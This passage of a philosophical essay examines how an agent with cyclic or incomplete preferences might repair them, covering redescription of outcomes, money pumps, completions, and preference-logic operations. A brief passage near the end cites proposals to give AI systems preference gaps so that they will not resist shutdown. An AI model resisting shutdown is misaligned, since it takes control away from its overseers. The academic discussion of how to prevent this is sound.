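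In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argued against Humeans who criticise only combinations of preferences, never a single one. If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no combination is irrational either. Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Alternatively, people may distinguish outcomes however they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. A Humean can't accept this "rational requirement of indifference", because it makes some individual preferences irrational.

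A requirement like this is hard to do without. In a well-known experiment that Mamou discusses, a disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But when the first programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. We can call these preferences inconsistent only if we assume that nobody has a reason to prefer "200 saved" to "400 dead", or the reverse.

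It is hard to decide which differences count. Mamou takes Broome's principle to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are a single outcome, whereas Filipović thinks Broome can distinguish them if staying at home really would be cowardly. We can't use the principle to settle this without first deciding whether it would be. In Filipović's variation, Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. Whether that feeling makes the day worse in the relevant sense depends on whether it is reasonable for him to mind, which is what the principle was meant to determine. If feeling silly counts, it is also unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't.

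According to Mamou, Philip Pettit holds that people want a prospect because of the properties it would have, so decision theory should distinguish outcomes by those properties and rely on everyday psychology to identify them. This handles the dinner guest well but doesn't remove every cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and the other balls seem equally attractive in each comparison. The cycle remains even if the description of each box lists every ball. Herb, however, can say that being offered beside Volkswagen is a property he cares about. A ban on properties that involve the alternatives would exclude this one, but it would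 also exclude Maurice's cowardice and the guest's politeness. Mamou adds that Pettit gives little support for relying on everyday psychology.

James Dreier proposed a test that a Humean can accept. Since Maurice ranks Hᵣ above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, he should also prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is no longer Hᵣ. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his finer preferences are transitive; otherwise, the cycle was real.

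Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She prefers skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her preferences seem just as reasonable. But the test seems to compare the wrong pair of options. Her reasons distinguish two versions of Rome rather than two versions of home, and she passes if the test asks about Rome without the homesickness. Mamou foresees this reply and objects that people would then have to check every such imaginary comparison. That makes coherence laborious to verify, but it doesn't show that the test gives wrong answers. Filipović's more serious objection is that Herb can pass too, because he may well prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen.

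Even so, some preferences fail the test, including the job-seeker's. She doesn't care which offers she turned down. Job A has the same pay, work and commute whether the alternative was B or C, so by her two-out-of-three rule she prefers C to both versions of A, and her preferences still form a cycle under the finer description. This partly answers Tversky, because a person can always redescribe her options but may still have cyclic preferences among the redescribed ones.

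Redescription also doesn't change Maurice's behaviour, so it doesn't protect him from a money pump. Suppose he is booked to go mountaineering. He pays to switch to Rome, then pays to stay at home. When the trader offers him the mountains again, staying at home becomes cowardly, and he pays to go. Broome thinks this proves nothing about Maurice's rationality, because the trader has in effect stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader needs no knowledge that Maurice lacks. Broome's reply may clear Maurice of incoherence, but Maurice still loses money, and avoiding such losses was a large part of the case for repairing cycles.

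Filipović would rather keep the three coarse options and accept that transitivity is not always required. Maurice could then keep his cyclic preferences and take the first holiday that is good enough. But coarse descriptions also have a drawback. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that if options are bare bundles of goods, the theory doesn't allow people to care about what is left for others, as the polite guest does, and so misrepresents what they value.

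### Splitting one job into two

Redescribing the options can't remove the job-seeker's cycle, but it can change which repair is smallest. Suppose employer A lets her start on either Monday or Tuesday, and she doesn't mind which. She now has four options, A₁, A₂, B and C. The logic of preference assumes a specified set of alternatives, usually mutually exclusive ones, and these four meet that condition as well as the original three did. She prefers both versions of A to B, and C to both versions of A, so she now has five strict preferences instead of three.

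| Repair | Resulting ranking | Reversals with one job A | Reversals with A₁ and A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse B ≻ C | C, A, B | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse C ≻ A | A, B, C | 1 | 2 |
| Reverse A ≻ B | B, C, A | 1 | 2 |

The earlier six-way tie is gone, and the smallest repair is now C ≻ A ≻ B, the ranking by closeness to home. Counting changed pairs gives the same answer. Each version of A forms its own cycle with B and C, and making either cycle transitive takes at least two changes. Only the comparison of B with C belongs to both cycles, so reversing it is the only way to make both transitive with two changes.

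Splitting B instead selects A, B, C, and splitting C selects B, C, A. In each case the job that beats the split one ranks first, because it now has two victories and reversing both would be a larger change. The earlier proof that no neutral measure can break the tie doesn't apply, since swapping the names around now changes the list. But she has learned nothing about the jobs, and her values haven't changed.

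Adding information about how firmly the job-seeker holds each preference doesn't necessarily help. With commitments of 8 to A ≻ B, 5 to B ≻ C and 3 to C ≻ A, she lost least by giving up C ≻ A. But if A is split into two versions and each carries the full commitment, she loses 6 by giving up C ≻ A and only 5 by giving up B ≻ C, so she should give up B ≻ C instead. The splitting also has no natural limit. With ten start dates, she would lose 30 by giving up C ≻ A.

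### The same problem in changing beliefs

Belief revision has a similar problem. Abe and Bob, who disagreed about Ms Smith's vote after hearing the same news, had the same beliefs but different bases. The choice of base matters even more if an agent restores consistency by dropping as few sentences as possible, because giving up a belief that she has recorded in two equivalent sentences requires two deletions. Belief sets avoid this because they already contain every equivalent sentence. The job-seeker can't use the same solution, because adding all the consequences of transitivity to her cycle erases its direction.

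Belief sets don't solve the whole problem either, since a measure of distance can depend on the vocabulary. The philosopher David Miller showed this in the 1970s for distance from the truth. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster said it would be cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake, and another said cold, dry and still, which is three. Miller then defined weather as "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Together with "hot", these two words can describe everything the ordinary ones can.

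| Weather | Ordinary vocabulary | Miller's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Hot, rainy, windy | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
| First forecast | Cold, rainy, windy | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan |
| Second forecast | Cold, dry, still | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan |

In Miller's vocabulary, the first forecaster made three mistakes and the second made one. The same reversal occurs when revising beliefs by making the fewest changes. Suppose someone believes that it is hot, rainy and windy, and then learns that it is cold. If she counts changes in ordinary vocabulary, she will still believe that it is rainy and windy, but in Miller's vocabulary the smallest change is to conclude that it is dry and still.

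Most people will reply that "rainy" is a more natural word than "Minnesotan", and that a job is a more natural unit than a job with a start date. That seems right, but it doesn't follow from logic. For the weather, one might judge naturalness by which words appear in good explanations. It is harder to say how to judge it for options, except by what the agent cares about.

### Correcting for duplicates

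One correction is to give each job a total weight of one, divided among its versions, and to measure the size of each reversal by the product of the two options' weights. If A₁ and A₂ weigh a half each, reversing C ≻ A for both versions has a total size of ½ + ½ = 1. The three-way tie returns, however many start dates there are.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory has a comparable feature. As Mamou explains, the desirability of staying at home is the average of its desirability with and without cowardice, weighted by how likely each is:

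Des(H) = Des(H and coward) × P(coward | H) + Des(H and not coward) × P(not coward | H).

Dividing an option into parts therefore leaves the value of the whole unchanged. But Mamou points out that this doesn't settle whether Maurice was evaluating the whole or one of its parts when he stated his preferences. Weights leave a similar question open, because someone has to decide which entries are versions of the same job. Entries that differ only in start date clearly are, but positions at two branches of the same firm, ten minutes apart and with different managers, could be counted as one job or two.

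Another approach is to use measures that duplicates don't affect. For example, under Hansson's basic condition, reversing B ≻ C doesn't count as smaller than reversing both C ≻ A₁ and C ≻ A₂, because it is not part of that change. But these measures produce more ties. If acyclicity is the standard, two extra repairs separate the versions of A. One drops C ≻ A₁ and A₂ ≻ B, which puts A₁ first and A₂ last. The job-seeker can exclude both repairs by insisting that the start date makes no difference.

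Adding preferences from most to least firm, without totalling their firmness, also works when one preference is the least firm. With commitments of 8, 5 and 3, she adds both versions of A ≻ B, then B ≻ C, and rejects both versions of C ≻ A, just as she would with a single job A. Nicolaus Tideman proposed the same procedure for elections in 1987, with the size of majorities instead of firmness, so that near-copies of a candidate would not change the result. As before, the procedure doesn't help if she holds all three preferences equally firmly.

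Comparisons alone can't identify which options are duplicates, so they aren't enough for the simpler approach of merging duplicates before counting. A₁ and A₂ compare the same way with every other option, but so do neighbours in any ranking. The diner who held A ≻ B ≻ C preferred both the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants to the Chinese one. If she merges those two, her new preference for Chinese over Afghan food leads to C ≻ A ≻ B. She had also preferred the Afghan restaurant to both the Bangladeshi and Chinese ones. Merging that pair instead leads to B ≻ C ≻ A, so her choice of which pair to merge breaks the tie between the two rankings.

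The remaining proposal is to define the options by what the agent has reason to distinguish. Gustafsson does something similar when he defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Mamou argues that decision theory always assumes such a description. Maurice can't claim that both his list of three and his list of four are complete, and choosing between them belongs to a separate theory of representation. On this view, Maurice's reindividuation only corrects a bad record of what he preferred, so it isn't a repair.

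Letting an agent's interests decide both what counts as an outcome and how the outcomes rank risks circularity, because outcomes will tend to be defined in whatever way the ranking requires. Filipović calls this problem double evaluation. For example, if Herb is asked for everything that matters to him, he will mention which other options were offered alongside Fiat. An outside standard, such as Broome's, avoids this problem, but then the repair no longer depends only on values the agent already has.

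The job-seeker is in a better position than Herb. She can decide which jobs are different using only values that aren't in dispute: pay, interest and closeness. She doesn't need the rule that produced her cycle, whether or not she later edits these criteria. A start date affects none of them, so A₁ and A₂ are one option and the tie stands.

This works less well when the difference is small but real. Suppose the two branches, A₁ and A₂, offer the same pay and work, but one is ten minutes closer to her home. Both are closer than B and farther than C. She cares about closeness, so she has a reason to distinguish them, and the count then favours C ≻ A ≻ B, the ranking by closeness to home. If she had already decided that only pay matters, the branches would be one option, and the ranking by pay would still tie for smallest. Having a reason to distinguish the branches does not by itself justify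 counting every comparison with them twice. How much the ten minutes should count depends on how much closeness matters relative to pay and interest, which the repair was meant to settle.

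## Whether gaps need to be filled

Removing the job-seeker's cycle still leaves her unable to compare D, the fourth offer, with A, B or C. If coherent preferences have no gaps, she also has to settle how D compares with each of them.

By the standard of completeness, every gap is a fault. Coherent extendability is a weaker standard. It allows gaps as long as the agent could fill all of them without reversing a preference she holds or breaking another requirement, such as transitivity. A full ranking that fills the gaps in this way is called a completion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this standard to Richard Jeffrey and reports that most decision theorists follow him. Mark Kaplan, James Joyce and Richard Bradley have defended versions of it.

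According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), defenders of completeness often point out that people have to choose in the end. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, preferences are automatically complete, because the job-seeker will do something when she has to decide between A and D. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and on that view picking D doesn't show that she thinks it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions, for example, whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox theory gives no advice to people with gaps, although gaps are very common in ordinary life. They think this is a reason to revise the theory.

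Gustafsson, who defends completeness, treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On this view, people don't need to store a verdict on every pair of options, much as a calculator doesn't need to store a list of sums if it has a method of addition. This answers the complaint that completeness is too demanding for limited minds, but it doesn't help the job-seeker, who has tried to compare D with the other jobs and failed.

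### What the completions have in common

Suppose she has repaired her cycle and holds A ≻ B ≻ C. D could go above A, between A and B, between B and C, or below C. If ties are allowed, D could also tie with A, B, or C. Each of the four strict rankings keeps all her preferences, and those preferences don't determine which one to choose.

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a completion exists whenever strict preferences form a strict partial order, meaning that they are transitive and contain no cycle. For a finite list of options, we can build one by choosing any unranked pair, X and Y, and putting X above Y, along with any other rankings that transitivity then requires. This could create a cycle only if Y was already above X, but then the pair would not have been unranked. Repeating this step eventually fills every gap.

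One could just as well have put Y above X, so for every gap, some completions rank the pair one way and some the other. It follows that a strict partial order contains exactly the preferences that all its completions share, a theorem Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller published in 1941. The job-seeker's four completions all contain A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C, but they differ on every comparison with D. The completion with D first and the one with D last are enough to show this.

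If the job-seeker fills the gap, she adds a preference that her original ones don't support, though she may have other grounds for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes gaps that a person could fill in only one way, because she has a complete ranking and needs only to find it by reflection or investigation. Other gaps could be filled in several ways or in none, as when someone can't say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The theorem can't be used to tell which kind of gap the job-seeker has, because it concerns only what follows from her existing comparisons.

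Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't cover indifference or intransitive preferences. A later theorem by the economist Kotaro Suzumura covers both, and Sami Petersen uses it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Suzumura's theorem, a completion exists exactly when the agent has no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference. The job-seeker's original cycle therefore has no completion, so she can't repair it by adding preferences. The condition also rules out a completion for someone who judges A and B equally good, judges B and C equally good, and prefers C to A. This person has no cycle of strict preferences, but a full ranking would have to put C both level with A and above it. Having no cycle of strict preferences guarantees a completion only for agents without indifferences.

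Suzumura's condition also allows the smallest repair of the cycle, in which the job-seeker drops C ≻ A and leaves A and C unranked. Every completion of A ≻ B and B ≻ C puts A above C, so she could fill this gap without making an arbitrary choice, unlike the gaps involving D. Extendability doesn't require her to fill it.

### Why a gap is not a tie

The small-improvement argument is the usual reason not to count D as exactly as good as A, though doing so might seem simplest. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album, since she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she wasn't indifferent. Similarly, if the job-seeker counts D as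 exactly as good as A, she commits herself to taking D over A for any rise in D's pay, however small.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, found gaps and indifference hard to tell apart. As *Constructive Decision Theory* recounts, he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete whatever the agent's preferences, because she can't prefer each of two options to the other. But it treats gaps as ties, so it may not be transitive. For example, the egg with a dollar is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the plain egg, but the egg with a dollar is preferred to the plain egg.

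A defender of completeness could accept the example but describe it differently. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), an earlier article by Gustafsson, compares careers in law and as a clarinettist and sets out two standard interpretations. Either a rational person may neither prefer one career to the other nor be indifferent between them, or it may be indeterminate which of these attitudes she has. These interpretations match the two ways of lacking a preference that Hansson's preference models distinguish.

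### Gaps and gambles

Extendability is a stronger requirement when the options include gambles, because the completions must satisfy expected utility theory. Each completion comes from a utility function, which gives every outcome a number and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Decision theorists therefore usually represent an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions. She prefers one gamble to another if every function in the set ranks it higher.

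If her beliefs are also imprecise, the set has to cover probabilities too. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* removes completeness from a standard system of axioms for subjective probability and utility. The result is a convex set of expected utility functions, which includes every weighted average of its members. These functions may value the same outcome differently in different states of the world, and a stronger axiom is needed to make each one an ordinary pair of a probability function and a utility function.

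Sets of utility functions have a surprising consequence. Suppose the job-seeker compares three other jobs on pay and closeness to home, has one utility function for each criterion, and can't weigh the two against each other.

| Option | Utility by pay | Utility by closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Distant job | 5 | 1 |
| Nearby job | 1 | 5 |
| Compromise job | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the distant and nearby jobs | 3 | 3 |

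She has a gap between each pair of jobs. But both functions rank the compromise above the coin toss, so she has to prefer it to the toss, even though she doesn't prefer it to either job the toss could give her.

This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that she may prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, for incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with Independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two she prefers. An agent with complete preferences can satisfy both principles. If she keeps her gaps, she has to give up one of them, and it isn't obvious which one she should give up.

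### A money pump against gaps

The simplest money pump against gaps comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The job-seeker swaps A for D, then pays $10 to swap back. Her preferences allow the first swap, and they allow the second if the fee is too small to settle the comparison. She has then paid $10 for the job she started with. But her preferences also allow her to refuse the second swap, in which case the trader has only exchanged D for A. Gustafsson therefore doesn't think this would work as a way to exploit people.

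He uses it instead to argue for a principle of precaution. Knowingly paying for something she could have kept for free is irrational, so at least one of the two swaps must be. He thinks it is the first, because by the second she can no longer keep A for free and has no preference between the options that remain. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what she does afterwards, so the first swap is irrational even if she would refuse the second. She should therefore avoid any choice that could leave her worse off than its alternative and couldn't leave her better off.

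This principle lets him build a pump that does force her to pay. The trader makes up to four offers, and she knows about all of them in advance. Trading ends as soon as she accepts one, and if she refuses them all, she keeps A for free.

| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, minus $10 |
| 2 | A, minus $20 |
| 3 | D |
| 4 | D, minus $10 |

Suppose none of these fees is large enough to settle how A compares with D. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

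At offer 4, she might accept or refuse, since she can't compare A with D minus $10. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with D minus $10, which is worse than D, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to D, so she would accept it by the principle of precaution. At offer 2, she is then choosing between A minus $20 and D, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with A minus $20, which is worse than A minus $10, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to A minus $10. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $10, though she could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson adds that a longer series of such rounds could cost her a large sum.

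Oddly, caution makes her lose money. If she considered only the offer in front of her, she would refuse the first two offers, because she prefers A without a fee. Petersen proves more generally that an agent whose preferences meet Suzumura's condition can avoid forced losses of this kind without foresight, at least when the options involve no uncertainty. She might still lose money, for example by refusing D and then accepting D minus $10, but her preferences would never force her to.

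### Remembering what she turned down

Thornley proposes a policy that also removes this risk: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, once the job-seeker has refused A minus $10, she won't accept A minus $20. If she later refuses D, she won't accept D minus $10. She ends up with either A or D and pays nothing. She can foresee this at the first offer, so she can now safely refuse it.

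The policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose it did. She has turned down X, the policy stops her from taking Y because it is worse than X, and the only remaining option is Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, X is also better than Z. She would have known that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so she wouldn't have turned it down. If she didn't know what was coming, Thornley argues, her loss may be due to ignorance and needn't count against her preferences.

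Gustafsson replies that past options are sunk costs. When the trader offers her D minus $10, D without a fee is no longer available, so it shouldn't affect her choice. He also thinks that being certain she will follow a tie-breaking rule doesn't by itself block his argument. A critic would have to add that breaking the rule later would be irrational, which contradicts his assumption that only the options still open to her matter.

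But the usual objection to sunk costs is that people let them override what they now prefer, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The job-seeker has no preference between A and D minus $10, so the policy doesn't override any preference. She has to choose one of them anyway, and following the policy protects her from a loss. Gustafsson is right that her preferences between the remaining options don't explain her choice, but that is a problem only if nothing else may guide a rational choice. That is a strong assumption to use as the basis for requiring people to fill every gap.

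Another objection is that the policy fills the gaps gradually. Once the job-seeker has given up A for D, she will refuse to swap D for A minus $10, just as if she had come to prefer D. Petersen answers this for a similar rule, under which the agent compares whole plans and never continues with one that was worse than another available plan. If a mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. When the agent foresees her choices, the set of plans that were acceptable at the outset doesn't shrink. Options she had never thought of can make her act as if she had filled some gaps, but Petersen proves that there is a permanent limit to how far this can go. The limit depends on how many mutually incomparable options there are and doesn't rise with the number of choices she makes.

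Thornley and Petersen both write about AI. Some researchers had inferred from money pumps that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, which requires complete preferences. Thornley has also proposed designing systems with preference gaps so that they won't resist shutdown, and that proposal would fail if the gaps tended to disappear.

### Gaining from a commitment

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences pursue plans that are worse by their own standards, and that they would gain by committing in advance to act as if they had fuller preferences. In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth pictures such an agent as a group of subagents, each with a complete ranking. The agent makes a swap only if the swap benefits some subagents and harms none.

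The three jobs from the table illustrate the argument. A coin toss will give the job-seeker either the distant job or the nearby one, and she may then exchange it for the compromise. The subagent that cares about pay vetoes the exchange if she gets the distant job, and the subagent that cares about closeness vetoes it if she gets the nearby one. She therefore always keeps the job the toss gave her, and before the toss this outcome is worth 3 on average to each subagent. If the subagents had agreed in advance to exchange either job for the compromise, the outcome would have been worth 4 to each. Wentworth expects that a single agent with the same gaps would make the corresponding commitment, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics. Once the job-seeker had made that commitment, she would take the compromise over either job, as if she preferred it.

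Petersen replies that an agent who chooses among whole plans does not need a further commitment. In the example, the agent rules out never exchanging, because always exchanging is better by both utility functions. But she could also plan to exchange only the distant job, which is worth 2.5 by pay and 4.5 by closeness, or only the nearby job, which is worth 4.5 by pay and 2.5 by closeness. Neither plan is better or worse than always exchanging, so she still has three acceptable plans. She does need to stick to the one she picks. If she decides afresh after the toss, keeping the job she has is acceptable in either case, but a disposition to keep it in both cases is the plan she ruled out.

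Wentworth thinks this only moves the filling of the gaps to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, she behaves as if she had complete preferences that fit it. Petersen disagrees, because the agent might choose differently if she faced the same options again, which she wouldn't do if she had acquired a strict preference. They disagree partly about whether a gap belongs to an agent's attitudes or to her behaviour. Behaviour may matter more to someone who wants a machine to leave its off switch alone, but Petersen's reply is more relevant to the job-seeker, who wants to know whether her values are in order.

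The argument shows that she can't treat every gap as a reason to keep what she has, at least if sets of utility functions represent her preferences correctly. If she accepts Negative Dominance instead, she can deny that she prefers the compromise to the coin toss, so the commitment gains her nothing.

### What a filled gap does to the next revision

Filling a gap can also make later changes harder. Grüne-Yanoff's two diners both started with A ≻ B and B ≻ C. The one who had never compared A with C had a unique smallest revision, while the one who also held A ≻ C had a tie for the smallest revision.

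Every completion fills the gap in this case the same way, by putting A above C. This is a problem for Bradley's model of incomplete preferences, which represents an agent by a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions. Every desirability function that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the model can't distinguish the two diners. Hansson's framework can distinguish them, but only under acyclicity, so the result doesn't apply to an agent who insists on transitivity.

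The job-seeker's gaps involving D have the same advantage without that restriction. Suppose she holds A ≻ B ≻ C and later comes to prefer B to A. If D is unranked, she only has to reverse that one preference, which gives B ≻ A ≻ C. If she had filled the gaps by placing D between A and B, her new preference would create a cycle with A ≻ D and D ≻ B, and she would have to reverse one of those as well. The two possible results, B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ C and D ≻ B ≻ A ≻ C, are equally close to her old ranking, so ranking D creates a tie she wouldn't otherwise face. Placing D first or last would have avoided the tie, but she couldn't have known that when she filled the gaps.

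Ease of revision can't be the whole case for leaving gaps, since someone with no preferences at all would never have to revise any. The job-seeker has reasons for ranking A, B and C, and she would lose something she cares about by giving up that ranking, but she has no such reason for putting D between A and B.

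## Repairing the reasons behind preferences

The job-seeker prefers A to B because A pays more and is closer to home. The repairs so far change preferences like this one directly, without changing her three criteria or the two-out-of-three rule that turns the criteria into preferences. She could instead change the criteria or the rule, then derive her preferences from the result.

In 1963 the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, such as preferring claret to hock because one likes the taste, from extrinsic ones, such as preferring it because it is better for one's health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic, by Liu and van der Torre, describes a family of models for extrinsic preferences, each with one layer for the agent's reasons and another for the preferences that follow from them. In *Von Wright's "the logic of preference"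 revisited* (2010), Liu uses such a model to study changes in preference as well, a topic von Wright mentioned but did not explore thoroughly.

### Ordered lists of criteria

De Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, borrow their model from a theory in linguistics that selects the correct form of an utterance by testing candidates against strictly ranked constraints. The agent has a list of criteria, C₁ ≫ C₂ ≫ … ≫ Cₙ, ordered from most to least important, and each option either meets a criterion or fails it. She compares two options by the lexicographic rule. She goes down the list to the first criterion that only one of them meets, and prefers the option that meets it. If there is no such criterion, she is indifferent.

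In their example, Alice is buying a house and cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, in that order. Two houses are within her budget. Neither is good quality, but only one is in a nice neighbourhood, so she prefers that one.

Preferences that come from such a list are always transitive and complete. De Jongh and Liu also show that any complete ranking can come from some such list, and that about log₂ n + 1 criteria are enough for n options. We can therefore infer little about the criteria from the ranking.

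They define four ways of editing the list:

- Adding a criterion at the bottom only breaks ties, so it never reverses a preference.
- Adding a criterion at the top overrides the old ranking wherever one option meets the new criterion and the other fails it.
- Deleting the last criterion turns some preferences into indifference.
- Swapping two neighbouring criteria changes their relative importance, as when Alice wins a million dollars and puts quality above cost.

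Every edit produces another ordered list, so the new preferences are also transitive and complete. But no ordered list can produce the job-seeker's cycle, so she can't use these edits to repair it unless she first gives up her two-out-of-three rule.

Suppose she does, and puts pay at the top. Her criteria are full rankings of the jobs, and no two jobs pay the same, so pay settles every comparison. Interest and closeness then make no difference, so putting her criteria in order of priority amounts to adopting one master criterion.

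She can avoid this by using coarser criteria. Suppose a job meets a criterion unless it ranks last of the three jobs on it. Then A is well paid and near, B is well paid and interesting, and C is interesting and near.

| Order of criteria | Ranking | Old preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay ≫ closeness ≫ interest | A, B, C | C ≻ A |
| Pay ≫ interest ≫ closeness | B, A, C | C ≻ A and A ≻ B |

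The less important criteria now matter, and swapping them changes which job comes first. A small change to her priorities can therefore cause a larger change in her preferences.

Andreka, Ryan and Schobbens, in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, generalise the lexicographic rule to combine whole preference relations. They prove that only the generalised rule satisfies certain natural conditions, similar to those in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, so her two-out-of-three rule must violate at least one of them.

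Criteria can also have no order of priority. Van Benthem and Grossi's *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs* describes a rule under which one option ranks at least as high as another only if it has every listed property the other has. By this rule, the job-seeker loses all three of her preferences, since each job has a property that each of the others lacks.

A less drastic change is to delete one criterion and keep preferring whichever job wins on more of the rest. If she deletes closeness, B beats C on both pay and interest, but A and B win on one each, and so do A and C. She is left with B ≻ C and two gaps. To rank the jobs by pay alone, she would have to delete two criteria. Both repairs change two pairs, so they tied when she counted pairs, but deleting one criterion changes her reasons less. This breaks part of the earlier tie, although she still has to decide which criterion to delete.

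Thinking about reasons also helps with gaps, because some gaps come from missing information about the options. De Jongh and Liu describe three buyers who care most about cost and learn that one house is cheap, but hear nothing about the price of another. Alice prefers the cheap house straight away. Bob has no preference until he hears the other price. Carol has none either, but she will prefer the cheap house if she learns it is better in quality and neighbourhood, because it is then the better house whatever the other one costs. Only Alice's method always gives complete preferences. If the job-seeker can't rank D because she knows too little about it, she should ask the employer before editing anything.

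### Operations on the ranking itself

Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, start from the ranking and define operations that change it. In their example, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, and a friend says, "Let's take a trip!" If she accepts, she drops her judgement that staying at home is at least as good as the trip. She keeps her judgement that the trip is at least as good as staying at home, so she prefers the trip.

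Each suggestion concerns a property φ. It deletes ⟨X, Y⟩, the judgement that X is at least as good as Y, whenever Y has φ and X lacks it. If A and B are the only options, suggesting that A is better than B means taking φ to be the property of being A, which deletes ⟨B, A⟩.

A suggestion can make preferences incomplete. If she had preferred to stay at home, deleting that judgement would have left her with no judgement about how the two options compare. Two conflicting suggestions can have the same effect on someone who starts out indifferent, because each deletes one of the two judgements that make up her indifference.

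However, a suggestion never breaks transitivity. Suppose it deleted ⟨X, Z⟩ but kept ⟨X, Y⟩ and ⟨Y, Z⟩. Then Z has φ and X lacks it. If Y has φ, the suggestion would also have deleted ⟨X, Y⟩, and if Y lacks φ, it would have deleted ⟨Y, Z⟩. Either case contradicts the assumption that it kept both pairs.

Van Benthem and Liu also consider stronger operations, which are closer to commands.

| Operation | What it does | Preserves transitivity? | Preserves completeness? |
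|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Deletes judgements that an option without φ is at least as good as one with φ | Yes | Not always |
| Adding links | Makes every option with φ at least as good as every option without it | Not always | Yes |
| Radical upgrade | Puts every option with φ above every option without it, and keeps the old order within each group | Yes | Yes |

Adding links can fail even for a simple ranking. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Paris, and Paris to Rome. If she adds the judgement that every trip is at least as good as staying at home, then home ranks equal to both cities. But she still prefers Paris to Rome, so her preferences are inconsistent.

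Some of these operations match edits to the reasons. In *Supplement to Preference Logic*, Liu and van der Torre (2025) describe such a match for radical upgrade. Adding φ at the top of the criteria and then deriving the ranking gives the same result as deriving the ranking first and then upgrading it by φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a suggestion similarly matches adding φ alongside the existing criteria without ranking it against them.

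Deleting a criterion has no such match in the logic's standard language for changing relations, a result the entry credits to Liu. An example makes this plausible. Alice and her brother both prefer a cheap, badly built house to an expensive, well-built one. She cares about cost and then quality, and he cares only about cost. If cost stops mattering to them, she will prefer the well-built house and he will be indifferent. They had the same ranking for different reasons, much as Abe and Bob had the same beliefs but different bases. Someone who knows only the ranking therefore can't predict the effect of deleting a criterion.

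Van Benthem and Liu assume that the agent's preferences are transitive at the start, so their models contain no strict cycles, but their definitions can still be applied to the job-seeker's cycle. For any property that some but not all of the three jobs have, the cycle contains exactly one preference for a job without the property over a job with it. For the property of being well paid, which A and B have, that preference is C ≻ A. A suggestion deletes it and leaves A ≻ B and B ≻ C, which is a smallest acyclic repair. A radical upgrade reverses it and gives the ranking A, B, C. In both cases, her reason for the edit is that well-paid jobs are better. But she could equally have started from "interesting" or "near", and the logic doesn't determine which property to use.

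### When different reasons become motivating

Priority models explain a change of preference by a change in the list of criteria. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that something more basic stays fixed. At any time, only some properties of the options motivate the agent, and these make up her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. She finds x at least as good as y in state M exactly when

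{P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

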